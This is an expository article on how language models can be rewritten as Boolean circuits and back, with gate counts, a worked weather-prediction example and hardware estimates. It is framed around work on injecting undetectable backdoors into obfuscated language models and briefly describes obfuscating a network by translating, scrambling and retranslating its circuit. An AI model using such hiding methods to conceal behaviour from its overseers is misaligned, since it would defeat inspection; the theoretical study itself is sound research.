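# Neural networks as Boolean circuits over one-hot tokens, and what circuit size implies for hidden behaviour in language models

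## What does it mean to call a language model a Boolean circuit?

A large language model is a neural network that computes, from a stretch of text, how likely each possible next piece of text is. A Boolean circuit is a diagram of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns a fixed number of input bits into output bits. A language model multiplies and adds numbers, but it stores them in a limited number of bits and takes its input from a finite list of symbols, so one can in principle write out everything it computes as gates. One can also rebuild any circuit as a neural network, because a unit of the network can act as a gate. Complexity theorists, who study how much time, memory or hardware a computation needs, have proved theorems about Boolean circuits for decades. Because of this correspondence, some of those theorems also apply to language models, including theorems about whether a program can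 contain behaviour that nobody can find.

### Language models as functions

Before a model can process a text, a step called tokenization cuts the string of characters into tokens. A token may be a single character, a fragment of a word or a whole word, depending on the method. The vocabulary, written T, is the finite set of all tokens, and |T| is the number of tokens in it. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, define a language model as a function

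f : Tᵏ → Δ(T)

Here k is the context length, the number of tokens the model takes in at once. Tᵏ is the set of all sequences of k tokens, and Δ(T) is the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary. Empty tokens pad a prompt that is too short, and only the last k tokens count in a text that is too long. To generate text autoregressively, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and applies f again. Only the draw is random, and f stays the same from one token to the next, so the circuit needs to compute only a single application of f.

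The probabilities in a distribution in Δ(T) can be arbitrary real numbers, which a finite string of bits cannot record in general. An actual model stores each number in a fixed number of bits, called its precision, so its output is a list of |T| short bit strings, which a circuit can produce.

### Circuits, size and depth

Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, define a Boolean circuit as a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows in which no path returns to its starting node. Some nodes carry the input bits, and the rest are gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate outputs the opposite of its single input. Certain nodes are the circuit's outputs.

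A circuit is also a very plain kind of program, as Rao (2018), in *Lecture 2*, explains to his students: each gate is one line, and each line assigns one value. Take an alarm that should sound if a door (x₁) or a window (x₂) is open, unless somebody has switched the system off (x₃). Three gates are enough:

1. y₁ = x₁ OR x₂
2. y₂ = NOT x₃
3. y₃ = y₁ AND y₂

With the door open, the window shut and the system on, the input is 1, 0, 0. Then y₁ and y₂ are both 1, and so is the output y₃. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, in this case 3. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output, in this case 2, because the first two lines do not depend on each other and can run at the same moment. Depth is thus a measure of parallel time. (Conventions differ slightly. Arora and Barak count the input nodes as well, which would give the alarm a size of 6.)

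In *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) define both circuits and feedforward neural networks as graphs without loops in which each node takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function σ. The graph is a threshold circuit if σ outputs 1 for sums of at least zero and 0 otherwise, and an ordinary neural network if σ is the ReLU, max(0, x). Size and depth are defined the same way in both cases.

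A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, which suits a model with a fixed context length. It also cannot contain loops, which real computer chips need for memory. Arora and Barak explain in a footnote that any computation a chip of size C finishes in t steps can be done by a circuit of size O(C·t), meaning at most a constant multiple of C·t. Roughly, the circuit contains a separate copy of the chip for each step. This gives a crude proof that every language model is a circuit, because some machine, with its memory included in C, evaluates f in finite time. But the resulting circuit size depends on the machine as much as on the model, and a direct translation should give a better bound.

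Every function from n bits to m bits has a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, so merely having a circuit does not distinguish a language model from any other function. One can always store the answers in a look-up table, which takes O(n·2ⁿ) gates for a one-bit answer. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, the table would need 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, a number with 4,699 digits. Most functions have no circuit much smaller than such a table. Arora and Barak show this by noting that there are at most s³ˢ circuits of size s, too few to compute most functions unless s is very large. For n of 100 or more, almost every function from n bits to one bit needs at least 2ⁿ/(10n) gates. The claim that a language model has a circuit not hugely larger than the model itself is therefore substantial.

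### Writing tokens in bits

A circuit takes in bits, so each token needs a code. The one-hot vector of a token is a list of |T| bits with a single 1, whose position identifies the token. A binary code numbers the tokens and writes the number in base two. For m different values it needs log₂ m bits, rounded up, as the university course slides *State Machine Encoding* put it. With a toy vocabulary of four tokens:

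| Token | One-hot | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0001 | 00 |
| cat | 0010 | 01 |
| sat | 0100 | 10 |
| down | 1000 | 11 |

The gap grows quickly with vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the one-hot code takes 50,000 bits per token and the binary code takes 16, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens needs 50 million input wires in one-hot code and 16,000 in binary.

One-hot codes are wasteful but convenient. A circuit with one-hot inputs can test whether a token is number 17 by reading a single wire, whereas a circuit with binary inputs has to combine all 16 of its wires for that token. One-hot vectors also suit a network's first step, which is to look up the token's list of numbers, because multiplying a one-hot vector by a matrix of weights picks out that list. The choice is easy to reverse, since a circuit can convert the binary code to the one-hot code with 15 AND gates per vocabulary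 token and a few shared NOT gates, or about 750,000 gates in total. Similarly, Rao notes that replacing an alphabet Γ with bits slows a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by a factor of only O(log |Γ|).

Only 50,000 of the 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of 50,000 bits are one-hot. The language model is undefined on the rest, so the circuit's designer has to choose an output for each.

### Overhead, equivalence and access

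A translation has polynomial overhead if the translated object is larger than the original by at most a fixed power of the original's size. The overhead stays polynomial when one translation follows another. If the first takes size s to s² and the second takes s to s³, together they take s to s⁶. Theorists usually call such a translation "efficient", and Magen and colleagues define the word this way. The result of an efficient translation can still be very large. A model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has a size of 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits, and the square of that is about 2.6 × 10²⁰. Arora and Barak raise this objection, asking in what sense a circuit of size n¹⁰⁰ is practical. They answer in part that theorists hope to prove that certain problems lack even circuits of that size, and a generous definition makes such a result stronger.

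Two circuits are functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every possible input. The alarm has an equivalent with four gates, which checks the door and the window separately:

1. z₁ = NOT x₃
2. z₂ = x₁ AND z₁
3. z₃ = x₂ AND z₁
4. z₄ = z₂ OR z₃

Checking eight inputs is enough to confirm that it always agrees with the first version. For a language model, the same check would have to cover every possible prompt. Two circuits are not equivalent if they disagree on even one prompt or, if the definition covers all bit strings, on even one string that encodes no prompt.

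Whether an examiner can tell two equivalent circuits apart depends on what they are allowed to see. With black-box access, the examiner can only submit inputs and observe outputs, so the two alarms look identical. With white-box access, the examiner has the complete description, which is the gate diagram for a circuit, or the architecture and all the weights for a neural network. They can then see that one alarm has three gates and the other has four. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, makes much the same distinction between behavioural interpretability, which works from input–output pairs in a finite test set, and mechanistic interpretability, which examines internal computations and parameters.

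### The other meaning of "circuit"

Interpretability researchers use "circuit" in a different sense. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied it to a "computational subgraph" of a trained network, which is a set of features and the weights that connect them. A feature is a direction in a layer's activity that seems to represent something. One of their examples is from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which detectors for simple lines and curves feed into a detector for more exact curves. For language models, Barez and colleagues cite a pair of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that together let a model pick up patterns from its prompt.

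An interpretability circuit is a part of a network that researchers find by investigation, and its connections carry real-valued quantities. Researchers may judge it successful if it recovers the model's performance on a chosen set of queries. A Boolean circuit for a language model covers the whole model, carries only bits and is produced by mechanical translation. It has to be right on every prompt, but it need not explain anything. The shared vocabulary is even more confusing because Olah and colleagues found interpretability circuits in a vision network that compute AND, OR or XOR (one or the other but not both) of visual features.

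### From nerve nets to Remark 4.8

The link between neural networks and logic is older than the modern electronic computer. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, started from the observation that a nerve cell either fires or does not. The statement "this neuron fires at time t" is therefore either true or false, and logic applies to it. They wanted to calculate what a given net will do and to find a net that behaves in a specified way.

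For nets without loops, they showed how to turn a net into a formula and a formula into a net. To get a formula from a net, they listed, for each neuron, every combination of exciting inputs strong enough to reach its threshold, joined the combinations by OR, and added the condition that no inhibiting input fires. They then replaced each inner neuron with its own formula until only the sense receptors remained. This process ends because the net has no loops. To get a net from a formula, they drew small nets for a delay, for OR, for AND and for "this AND NOT that", and built everything else from these. Their nets could not fire without some excitation, so they could not compute NOT by itself, and the formulas they could realise were those that are false when all inputs are false.

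They used the example of an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin briefly, but cold if the contact lasts longer. Their net reproduces this with a "heat" neuron that fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier.

In their 1943 paper, McCulloch and Pitts noted that indefinitely many differently built nets realise any given formula, and that inference from overt behaviour back to the net "is not unique". Such nets are functionally equivalent, so someone with only black-box access can't tell them apart. The paper's theorems also put no limit on size. For a neuron with 40 equal inputs that fires when at least 20 are active, their formula lists more than 137 billion combinations, while a circuit that adds up the inputs in binary and compares the total with 20 needs some hundreds of gates.

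Parberry's book *Circuit complexity and neural networks* (1994) has chapters on the Boolean neuron and on threshold circuits. *Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks* (2023) shows how to translate general neural networks into programs of Boolean logic, with a small increase in size and a short delay. The translation uses one-hot codes for the numbers inside the network too, with β bits for each digit in base β.

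Kalavasis and colleagues write in Remark 4.8 that if each token is represented by its one-hot vector, the operations of a language model "can be directly mapped to a Boolean circuit" of size O(sz(f), |T|). Conversely, they write, one can transform a Boolean circuit C into a neural network of size O(sz(C)) by interpreting the circuit's outputs as one-hot vectors. For a network, sz is the number of bits that store the parameters, so M parameters of 64 bits have size 64·M, and for a circuit it is the number of gates.

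The remark has no detailed proof, and its bounds depend on details it omits, such as how many times a model reuses each weight. The same paper does prove translations for networks that take real numbers between 0 and 1 as inputs, with polynomial overhead and a small rounding error. It treats the language-model case as easier because tokens are already discrete.

Kalavasis and colleagues use the correspondence between neural networks and Boolean circuits to apply a idea from cryptography to networks. Obfuscation scrambles a circuit while preserving what it computes. They show that if a certain strong form of obfuscation exists for Boolean circuits, then neural networks can be obfuscated too. The procedure is to translate the network into a circuit, scramble the circuit and translate the result back.

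A lower bound on circuit size implies a lower bound on model size. Suppose every circuit for some task needs more than S gates, and the translation turns a model of size s into a circuit of at most sᶜ gates. Then any model that performs the task must be larger than S^(1/c), because otherwise it would translate into a circuit of at most S gates. The larger c is, the weaker the bound on model size. A theorem about circuit depth carries over only if the translation also limits how much depth grows.

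When theorems about what circuits *can* do are applied to neural networks, they show only that a network with a given property exists, and training may never arrive at such a network. McCulloch and Pitts were similarly cautious about their own result, writing that neither of them "conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

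## How is a language model turned into a Boolean circuit?

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer is a neural network that holds a vector, or list of w numbers, for each position in the prompt and revises these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which every position takes in information from other positions, and a feedforward step, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the network multiplies the final position's vector by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The circuit replaces each of these operations with gates, in the order the model performs them.

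### Looking up the tokens

With one-hot codes, the circuit has k|T| input wires, |T| for each position. The model looks up each token's vector in a table that holds w numbers of p bits for every token. The circuit can do this look-up with OR gates alone. Suppose the first bit of the first number is 1 for "cat", "dog" and "horse" and 0 for all other tokens. The circuit computes that bit by joining the three tokens' wires with two OR gates. In general, a bit that is 1 for m tokens takes m − 1 two-input OR gates, so the look-up at one position takes fewer gates than the table has 1s.

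The circuit has no loops, so it cannot reuse the same gates for the next token and needs a separate copy of the look-up for each position. Because each copy serves one fixed position, the designer can build the model's positional encoding into it as constants.

### Adding and multiplying

A circuit can add binary numbers the way people do on paper, column by column with a carry. A half adder adds two bits: an XOR gate gives the digit and an AND gate gives the carry. A full adder also adds the carry from the previous column, using two half adders and an OR gate. If XOR counts as a single gate, a half adder needs two gates and a full adder needs five. With only AND, OR and NOT, a half adder needs four, because a XOR b equals (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), and the AND in the second bracket also gives the carry. A full adder then needs nine.

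An 8-bit array multiplier also works like long multiplication on paper. It uses 64 AND gates to multiply every bit of one number by every bit of the other, then 48 full adders and 8 half adders to add up the rows. That comes to 64 + 48 × 5 + 8 × 2 = 320 two-input gates, or 528 gates with only AND, OR and NOT. Handling negative numbers takes slightly more gates.

Most multiplications in a trained model are by a fixed weight, so they need fewer gates than multiplying two variable numbers. To multiply x by 5, which is 101 in binary, the circuit adds x to 4x, and getting 4x from x only means connecting the wires two places further along. For the same reason, multiplying by 64 takes no gates. An 8-bit weight with four 1s takes three additions, or roughly 120 gates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, report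 a similar reduction in transistors. They designed a chip with built-in weights from gpt-oss 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Those weights are 4-bit numbers, and a multiplier for one fixed weight takes 42.5 transistors on average, about a sixth of what a general 4-bit multiplier takes.

Rearranging the sum saves even more. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so Liu and colleagues add up all the inputs that share a weight a and multiply each total by a once, since ax₁ + ax₂ + … = a(x₁ + x₂ + …). A sum of 2,880 products then needs 16 multipliers instead of 2,880.

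The product of two 8-bit integers has up to 16 bits, and a sum of 4,096 such products has up to 28. The circuit can carry all 28 bits and shorten the result at the point where the model does. Floating-point numbers, which consist of some leading digits and an exponent, need more care. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, point out that the exact sum of 1 and 2ᶜ has c + 1 significant bits, and that real computers discard the smaller number if c is large. They therefore define a transformer with approximate addition. Approximate additions can give different totals in different orders, so the model is a definite function only once the order is fixed. The circuit has to use the same order to match the model bit for bit.

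### Attention, softmax and tables

Merrill and Sabharwal write the output of one attention head at position i as

aᵢ = Σⱼ (s(hᵢ, hⱼ) / Zᵢ) · hⱼ, with Zᵢ = Σⱼ s(hᵢ, hⱼ)

Here hⱼ is the vector at position j, s measures how relevant position j is to position i, and dividing by Zᵢ makes the relevance weights sum to 1. In a standard transformer, s multiplies the corresponding entries of two vectors derived from hᵢ and hⱼ, adds the products, scales the sum, and takes its exponential. Softmax over the vocabulary also takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials.

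The circuit can use adders and multipliers for the sums and products, and tables for the exponential and the division. Merrill and Sabharwal, extending a result by Hao and colleagues, prove that any function from q bits to m bits has a circuit of at most 2^q + q + m gates, if AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. The circuit has a NOT gate for each input bit, an AND gate to detect each possible input, and an OR gate for each output bit. An exponential from 8 bits to 8 bits takes at most 272 gates, or about 2,800 if each gate may have only two inputs. A function of two 16-bit numbers would take more than four billion gates by the same method. A sensible translation therefore uses tables for functions of a single number, such as 1/Z, and arithmetic for everything else. Normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, needs squares, a sum, a table for one over the square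 root, and w multiplications.

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof uses tables much more freely, even for the relevance s. This works because they assume that the whole vector at a position fits into c·log n bits for a prompt of n tokens, so a table for two vectors has n²ᶜ rows, which is polynomial in n. The assumption suits their aim of bounding the circuit's depth, but using such tables to convert a real model would be impractical. A vector of 4,096 8-bit numbers has 32,768 bits, so a table for two of them would have 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ rows.

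### The output

The circuit can output either |T| probabilities, each rounded to a fixed number of bits, or a single token in one-hot code. If the program always picks the most likely token, the circuit compares the scores and applies a rule for ties. If the program draws the token at random, the circuit needs extra input wires for random bits, because gates cannot produce randomness. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the circuit receives two random bits. It outputs the first token on 00 and 01, the second on 10 and the third on 11. For a large vocabulary, the circuit reads the random bits as a fraction between 0 and 1, computes running totals of the probabilities, and outputs the token whose running total is the first to exceed that fraction.

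With r random bits, every probability is a multiple of 1/2^r. For r = 16, a token with a true probability of one in a million either never appears or appears at least 15 times too often. Adding random bits reduces this error because each one halves the step between possible probabilities. The circuit is deterministic once the random bits are part of its input.

### A complete example with 81 gates

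A toy model shows the whole translation. Its vocabulary is sun, rain and snow, its context length is 2, and it predicts the next day's weather from the last two days. Each word in the prompt gives every candidate for the next word a score from 0 to 3. The model adds the two scores for each candidate and picks the candidate with the highest total. If there is a tie, it picks the tied candidate that comes first in the list.

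| Word in the prompt | Scores for sun, rain, snow if it is the older word | Scores for sun, rain, snow if it is the newer word |
|---|---|---|
| sun | 2, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 0 |
| rain | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| snow | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 3 |

The circuit has six input wires. Wires x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for sun, rain and snow as the older word, and x₄, x₅ and x₆ stand for the same three words as the newer word.

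The circuit first looks up the scores, each of which has a high bit and a low bit. The older word's score for sun is 2, 1 or 0, so its high bit is x₁ and its low bit is x₂, and neither takes a gate. Eight of the twelve bits are single wires like these. The other four take one OR gate each, so the look-up takes 4 gates: x₁ OR x₃ (the older word's low bit for rain), x₄ OR x₅ (the newer word's low bit for sun), x₄ OR x₆ (the newer word's low bit for rain) and x₅ OR x₆ (the newer word's low bit for snow).

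Next, the circuit adds two 2-bit scores for each candidate. Built from AND, OR and NOT gates, the half adder for the low bits takes 4 gates and the full adder for the high bits takes 9. That makes 13 gates per candidate, or 39 for three candidates.

The circuit then compares the three-bit totals for three pairs: sun with rain, sun with snow, and rain with snow. To test whether a ≥ b, it works upwards from the lowest bit and keeps the result so far in a bit c. It starts with c = a₀ OR NOT b₀. At each higher bit i, the new c is (aᵢ AND NOT bᵢ) OR (c AND (aᵢ OR NOT bᵢ)), so c keeps its old value if the two bits are equal and otherwise takes the value of aᵢ. Leaving aside the NOT gates, one comparison takes 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 gates, so three take 27. Inverting the three-bit totals for rain and snow adds 6 NOT gates, which makes 33 gates.

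Finally, write g₁ for "sun ≥ rain", g₂ for "sun ≥ snow" and g₃ for "rain ≥ snow". The circuit outputs sun if g₁ AND g₂, rain if (NOT g₁) AND g₃, and snow if NOT (g₂ OR g₃). That takes 5 gates.

| Stage | Gates |
|---|---|
| Look up the scores | 4 |
| Add the scores | 39 |
| Compare the totals | 33 |
| Choose the winner | 5 |
| Total | 81 |

For the prompt "sun rain", the input is 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The totals are 3 for sun, 3 for rain and 1 for snow. All three comparisons give 1, so the circuit outputs sun, which wins the tie with rain.

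There are only nine prompts, and going through them all reveals a much simpler rule. The next word is the same as the newer word, except that sun follows sun and rain. Four gates can compute this:

- sun = x₄ OR (x₁ AND x₅)
- rain = x₅ AND NOT x₁
- snow = x₆

The mechanical translation therefore gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit, and that bound can be much larger than the true size. The shortcut is easy to find with only nine prompts, but no known method finds the smallest circuit for a real model in a reasonable time.

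### Inputs that are not prompts

Six wires can carry 64 strings of bits, but only nine of them are prompts. The 81-gate and 4-gate circuits agree on those nine, but not on all of the other 55. If every wire carries 0, the larger circuit computes three totals of 0 and outputs sun, while the smaller one outputs all zeros. The two circuits are therefore not functionally equivalent in the sense that cryptographers need. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a method that makes equivalent circuits of equal size impossible to tell apart efficiently. In the definition that Kalavasis and colleagues use, two circuits are equivalent only if they agree on every string of input bits.

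Two faithful translations of the same table can still differ on invalid codes. Suppose the older word's wires for sun and snow both carry 1. The OR gates merge the two scores for rain bit by bit, so two scores of 1 give 1. A neural network would instead multiply the input by a matrix of scores, which adds the two scores and gives 2.

The designer can add a check that each block of wires contains exactly one 1. The check goes along the block and tracks whether a 1 has appeared and whether a second has. For a block of |T| wires, this takes 3|T| − 2 gates. In the toy example, two blocks take 7 gates each, one more gate combines the results, and three AND gates set the output to zero if the check fails. These 18 gates bring the larger circuit to 99 gates and the smaller one to 22, and the two now agree on all 64 strings. The designer can also make their sizes equal by padding the smaller one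 with 77 gates that do nothing.

The same check works for any two circuits that agree on all valid prompts. With 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, it takes about 150 million gates, which is negligible compared with the model. Binary token codes reduce the number of invalid strings but usually don't eliminate them. For 50,000 tokens, 16 bits give 65,536 codes, so 15,536 codes stand for no token.

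### How large is the circuit for a real model?

As an example, we use a model with 8 billion weights, 32 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and vectors of 4,096 numbers, which are roughly the dimensions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B. We assume that every number in the model has 8 bits, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the context is 1,000 tokens long.

A general multiplication takes 320 gates, and adding the product to a sum takes about 80 more, so each multiplication with its addition takes about 400 gates. The model uses nearly all of its weights at every position, so it performs about 8 × 10¹² multiplications.

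Attention adds more multiplications. In a typical language model, each position attends to itself and to the positions before it, so 1,000 positions form 500,500 pairs. For each pair, every layer does 4,096 multiplications to measure relevance and another 4,096 to collect information, which comes to about 262,000 per pair over all 32 layers.

| Part of the circuit | Operations | Gates |
|---|---|---|
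| Looking up tokens | 33 million bits | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| Multiplying by weights | 8 × 10¹² | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Attention between positions | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Exponentials in attention | 5 × 10⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹² |

The total is about 3.3 × 10¹⁵ gates, almost all of them for the weights. If XOR does not count as a gate, the total increases by a factor of less than two. Designing the circuit around constant weights cuts the total by about half. The grouping trick of Liu and colleagues reduces it to about a seventh of the original total, because 8-bit weights have only 256 possible values.

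Some models save computation by using only part of their weights for each token. The model in Liu and colleagues' design has 128 groups of weights called experts in each layer, and only 4 of them process each token. A directly translated circuit cannot save gates this way, because any expert might be needed. It has to contain all 128 at every position and then select the results of 4.

### Models built into chips

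An actual chip that runs a language model has far fewer transistors than the 3.3 × 10¹⁵ gates estimated above. Taalas, a company in Toronto, makes processors with a model's weights built into the hardware. Its HC1 chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, and according to Taalas' *Products* page it has 53 billion transistors. That is fewer than 7 transistors per weight, whereas the estimate has about 400,000 gates per weight.

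Most of this gap comes from the chip reusing its hardware. The chip has a clock and memory, so it can process one token after another on the same hardware, while a Boolean circuit needs separate gates for each of the 1,000 positions. Reuse accounts for a factor of 1,000 and leaves a factor of about 60.

Lower precision explains part of the rest. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the company's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, writes that the chip combines 3-bit and 6-bit weights, with some loss of quality. He also told The Next Platform, in *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), that a single transistor stores four bits and does the multiplication that goes with them. He would not explain how, and a transistor used this way is not a gate. The Next Platform thinks most of the chip's 53 billion transistors are very likely used for memory rather than arithmetic.

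One could also turn the chip into a loop-free circuit by copying it once for each clock step, as in Arora and Barak's argument. Taalas gives a speed of about 17,000 tokens per second. If the clock ran at a billion steps per second, each token would take about 59,000 steps, and 1,000 tokens processed one by one would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ transistors. That is roughly a thousand times the size of the direct translation, because most of each copy would only pass stored values to the next.

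The design by Liu and colleagues is a tested layout and a simulation, not a finished chip, but its published figures are more detailed. A straightforward version would need at least 200 transistors per weight to multiply and add, and the whole model would take up 176,000 square millimetres of silicon. Grouping the inputs by weight and encoding the weights in the wiring reduces this to 13,232 square millimetres, spread over 16 chips. The built-in weights take up 69% of each chip and the memory for attention 16.5%. The unit that calculates attention, softmax and the random choice of a token takes up only 3.4%, partly because the chip, like HC1, reuses it for every token.

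These chips are expensive to change. Replacing the model in a Taalas chip means making a new chip, which takes about two months, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), a report on the Russian news site ixbt.com. The large chip maker AMD nevertheless completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026.

### Testing the bound in Remark 4.8

Remark 4.8 bounds the circuit's size by O(sz(f), |T|), where sz(f) is the number of bits in the model's parameters. The notation doesn't specify how to combine the two quantities, but the natural reading is that the circuit grows in proportion to their sum.

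This is right for a network that uses each weight only once. If the k|T| input wires feed into layers in which every connection has its own weight, a network with M weights of p bits does M multiplications. An array multiplier takes about 6p² gates, so the multiplications take about 6Mp² gates in total, or 6p · sz(f), since sz(f) = Mp. For fixed p, the circuit's size is therefore proportional to sz(f). At 8-bit precision, it has about 50 gates per stored bit, including those for additions.

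A transformer uses most of its weights k times, and attention compares pairs of positions. With D layers, it performs about kM + k²wD multiplications. In the example above, with 1,000 tokens of context, the circuit has about 51,000 gates for each bit of sz(f). With the same weights and 100,000 tokens of context, it has about 13 million gates per bit. Above about 61,000 tokens, comparing positions takes more multiplications than applying the weights.

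These numbers are for one method of translation, and a cleverer one might produce a smaller circuit. For instance, multiplying the vectors at all positions by the same weights is a matrix multiplication, and some algorithms for this use fewer multiplications than the obvious one. But no method can achieve the linear bound for every transformer. For example, a transformer that outputs "yes" if a certain token appears anywhere in the prompt needs only a handful of weights, however long the context is, and their precision has to grow no faster than the logarithm of k. Its answer can depend on any of the k positions, so a circuit of two-input gates needs at least k − 1 gates to connect them all to the output. As k grows, this eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of sz(f) + |T|.

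It also exceeds any fixed power of sz(f) + |T|, because sz(f) grows only logarithmically in this example. The overhead is therefore polynomial only if the prompt length counts as part of the size. If it does, the polynomial bound follows from counting gates. A transformer has more than w weights in each layer, so wD is less than M, and the number of multiplications is at most 2k²M. Each multiplication takes about 6p² gates, so together they take at most 12k²p · sz(f) gates. The look-up takes at most k · sz(f) more, and the remaining steps add only polynomial terms if the circuit computes them with arithmetic instead of large tables. If a model stores a separate vector for each position, k is smaller than sz(f), so the overhead is polynomial in sz(f) and |T| alone.

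The error in the remark does not affect Theorem 4.9, the paper's main theorem about language models. In that theorem, Kalavasis and colleagues claim only that their procedure runs in polynomial time, and they list the number of input bits as one of the quantities the time depends on.

### Real numbers as inputs

An image classifier or a credit-scoring network takes inputs such as brightness or income, which can in principle be any real number in some range. A circuit cannot read such a number in full. Theorem 3.6 of Kalavasis and colleagues deals with this case, for a network f that takes n numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs one number between 0 and 1. The circuit reads the first b binary digits of each input and ignores the rest. (The paper calls this number k, which here stands for the context length.)

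The theorem applies when f is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most Lδ when no input changes by more than δ. In that case, there is a circuit whose output differs from that of f by at most L/2ᵇ, and its number of gates is polynomial in n, b and the size of the network. With L = 100 and b = 16, the error is at most about 0.0015.

Cutting off an input after b binary digits changes it by at most 1/2ᵇ, so the output of f changes by at most L/2ᵇ. The circuit computes f on the shortened inputs, and the argument requires this computation to be exact. A ReLU network whose weights are binary fractions can be computed exactly, because sums and products of binary fractions are also binary fractions and the number of digits grows only polynomially. A network with exponentials would need an additional allowance for rounding.

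To achieve an error of at most ε, the circuit has to read about log₂(L/ε) digits of each input, so even a sensitive network needs few extra digits. If each of 32 layers can double a change in its input, L may be as large as 2³², which adds only 32 digits. The output of f changes smoothly, but the circuit's output jumps where an input crosses from one b-digit value to the next. The theorem also limits these jumps. For two inputs x and x′, the circuit's outputs differ by at most L/2ᵇ⁻¹ plus L times the largest difference between corresponding numbers in x and x′. The first term covers the circuit's errors at x and x′, and the second covers the change in f. The reverse translation, from circuit to network, relies on this bound.

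No such error arises for language models, because a one-hot code identifies each token exactly. If the model is a program with fixed precision and a fixed order of operations, a circuit can reproduce every bit of its output on every prompt. This exact match does not depend on L, so it holds even when two prompts that differ in a single token have completely different outputs.

For the construction of the circuit, the proof of Theorem 3.6 says only that one compiles the network to machine code, and it refers to Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*. Their networks are simpler than those in the theorem, since all inputs are 0 or 1 and each neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. One of their examples is a neuron that outputs 1 if 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. If C is 0, either A or B is enough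 to reach the threshold, and if C is 1, the neuron needs both. The decimals thus disappear, and six gates compute the neuron exactly:

((NOT C) AND (A OR B)) OR (C AND (A AND B))

Shi and colleagues translate each neuron in this way and then connect the resulting circuits as the neurons were connected in the network.

Shi and colleagues turn each neuron into a decision diagram, a flowchart that tests the inputs one at a time in a fixed order. They chose it over a smaller circuit because many questions about such a diagram can be answered quickly. With n inputs and whole-number weights, the diagram has on the order of nW nodes, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. For 1,000 inputs and weights of up to 127, that can exceed 100 million nodes, while adding up the weights of the active inputs takes about 42,000 gates. Fixed-precision weights can be scaled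 to whole numbers, but each extra bit of precision roughly doubles W. Shi and colleagues note that the neurons may no longer be easy to analyse once they are joined into a network, and fixing this takes a further step that may need a lot of computation.

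## How is a Boolean circuit turned back into a neural network?

A ReLU unit, which replaces a negative sum with 0, can act as a logic gate if it has suitable weights and a suitable constant. Replacing each gate in a circuit with one or two of these units, connected in the same way as the gates, turns the circuit into a neural network. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, call this replacement "surgery" and give small ReLU networks for more than twenty kinds of gate, including gates for arithmetic and sorting. The network needs no training because the circuit determines its weights.

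### Gates from ReLU units

For bits x and y, the formulas are:

- NOT x = 1 − x
- x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)
- x OR y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)
- x XOR y = x + y − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1)

NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, as it should. The other three have four cases each:

| x | y | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | 1 − ReLU(1) = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 − ReLU(0) = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
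| 1 | 0 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 − ReLU(0) = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | ReLU(1) = 1 | 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

NOT doesn't need its own unit. A unit that takes NOT x as input can take x instead, with the opposite weight and an adjusted constant. The next unit can absorb the "1 −" in the OR formula in the same way.

No single ReLU unit can compute XOR. Suppose one could, with output ReLU(vx + wy + c). It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so c is at most 0. It must output 1 when only one input is 1, so v and w both equal 1 − c. When both inputs are 1, the unit then outputs 2 − c, which is at least 2, instead of 0. The XOR formula avoids this by combining a unit's output with x and y.

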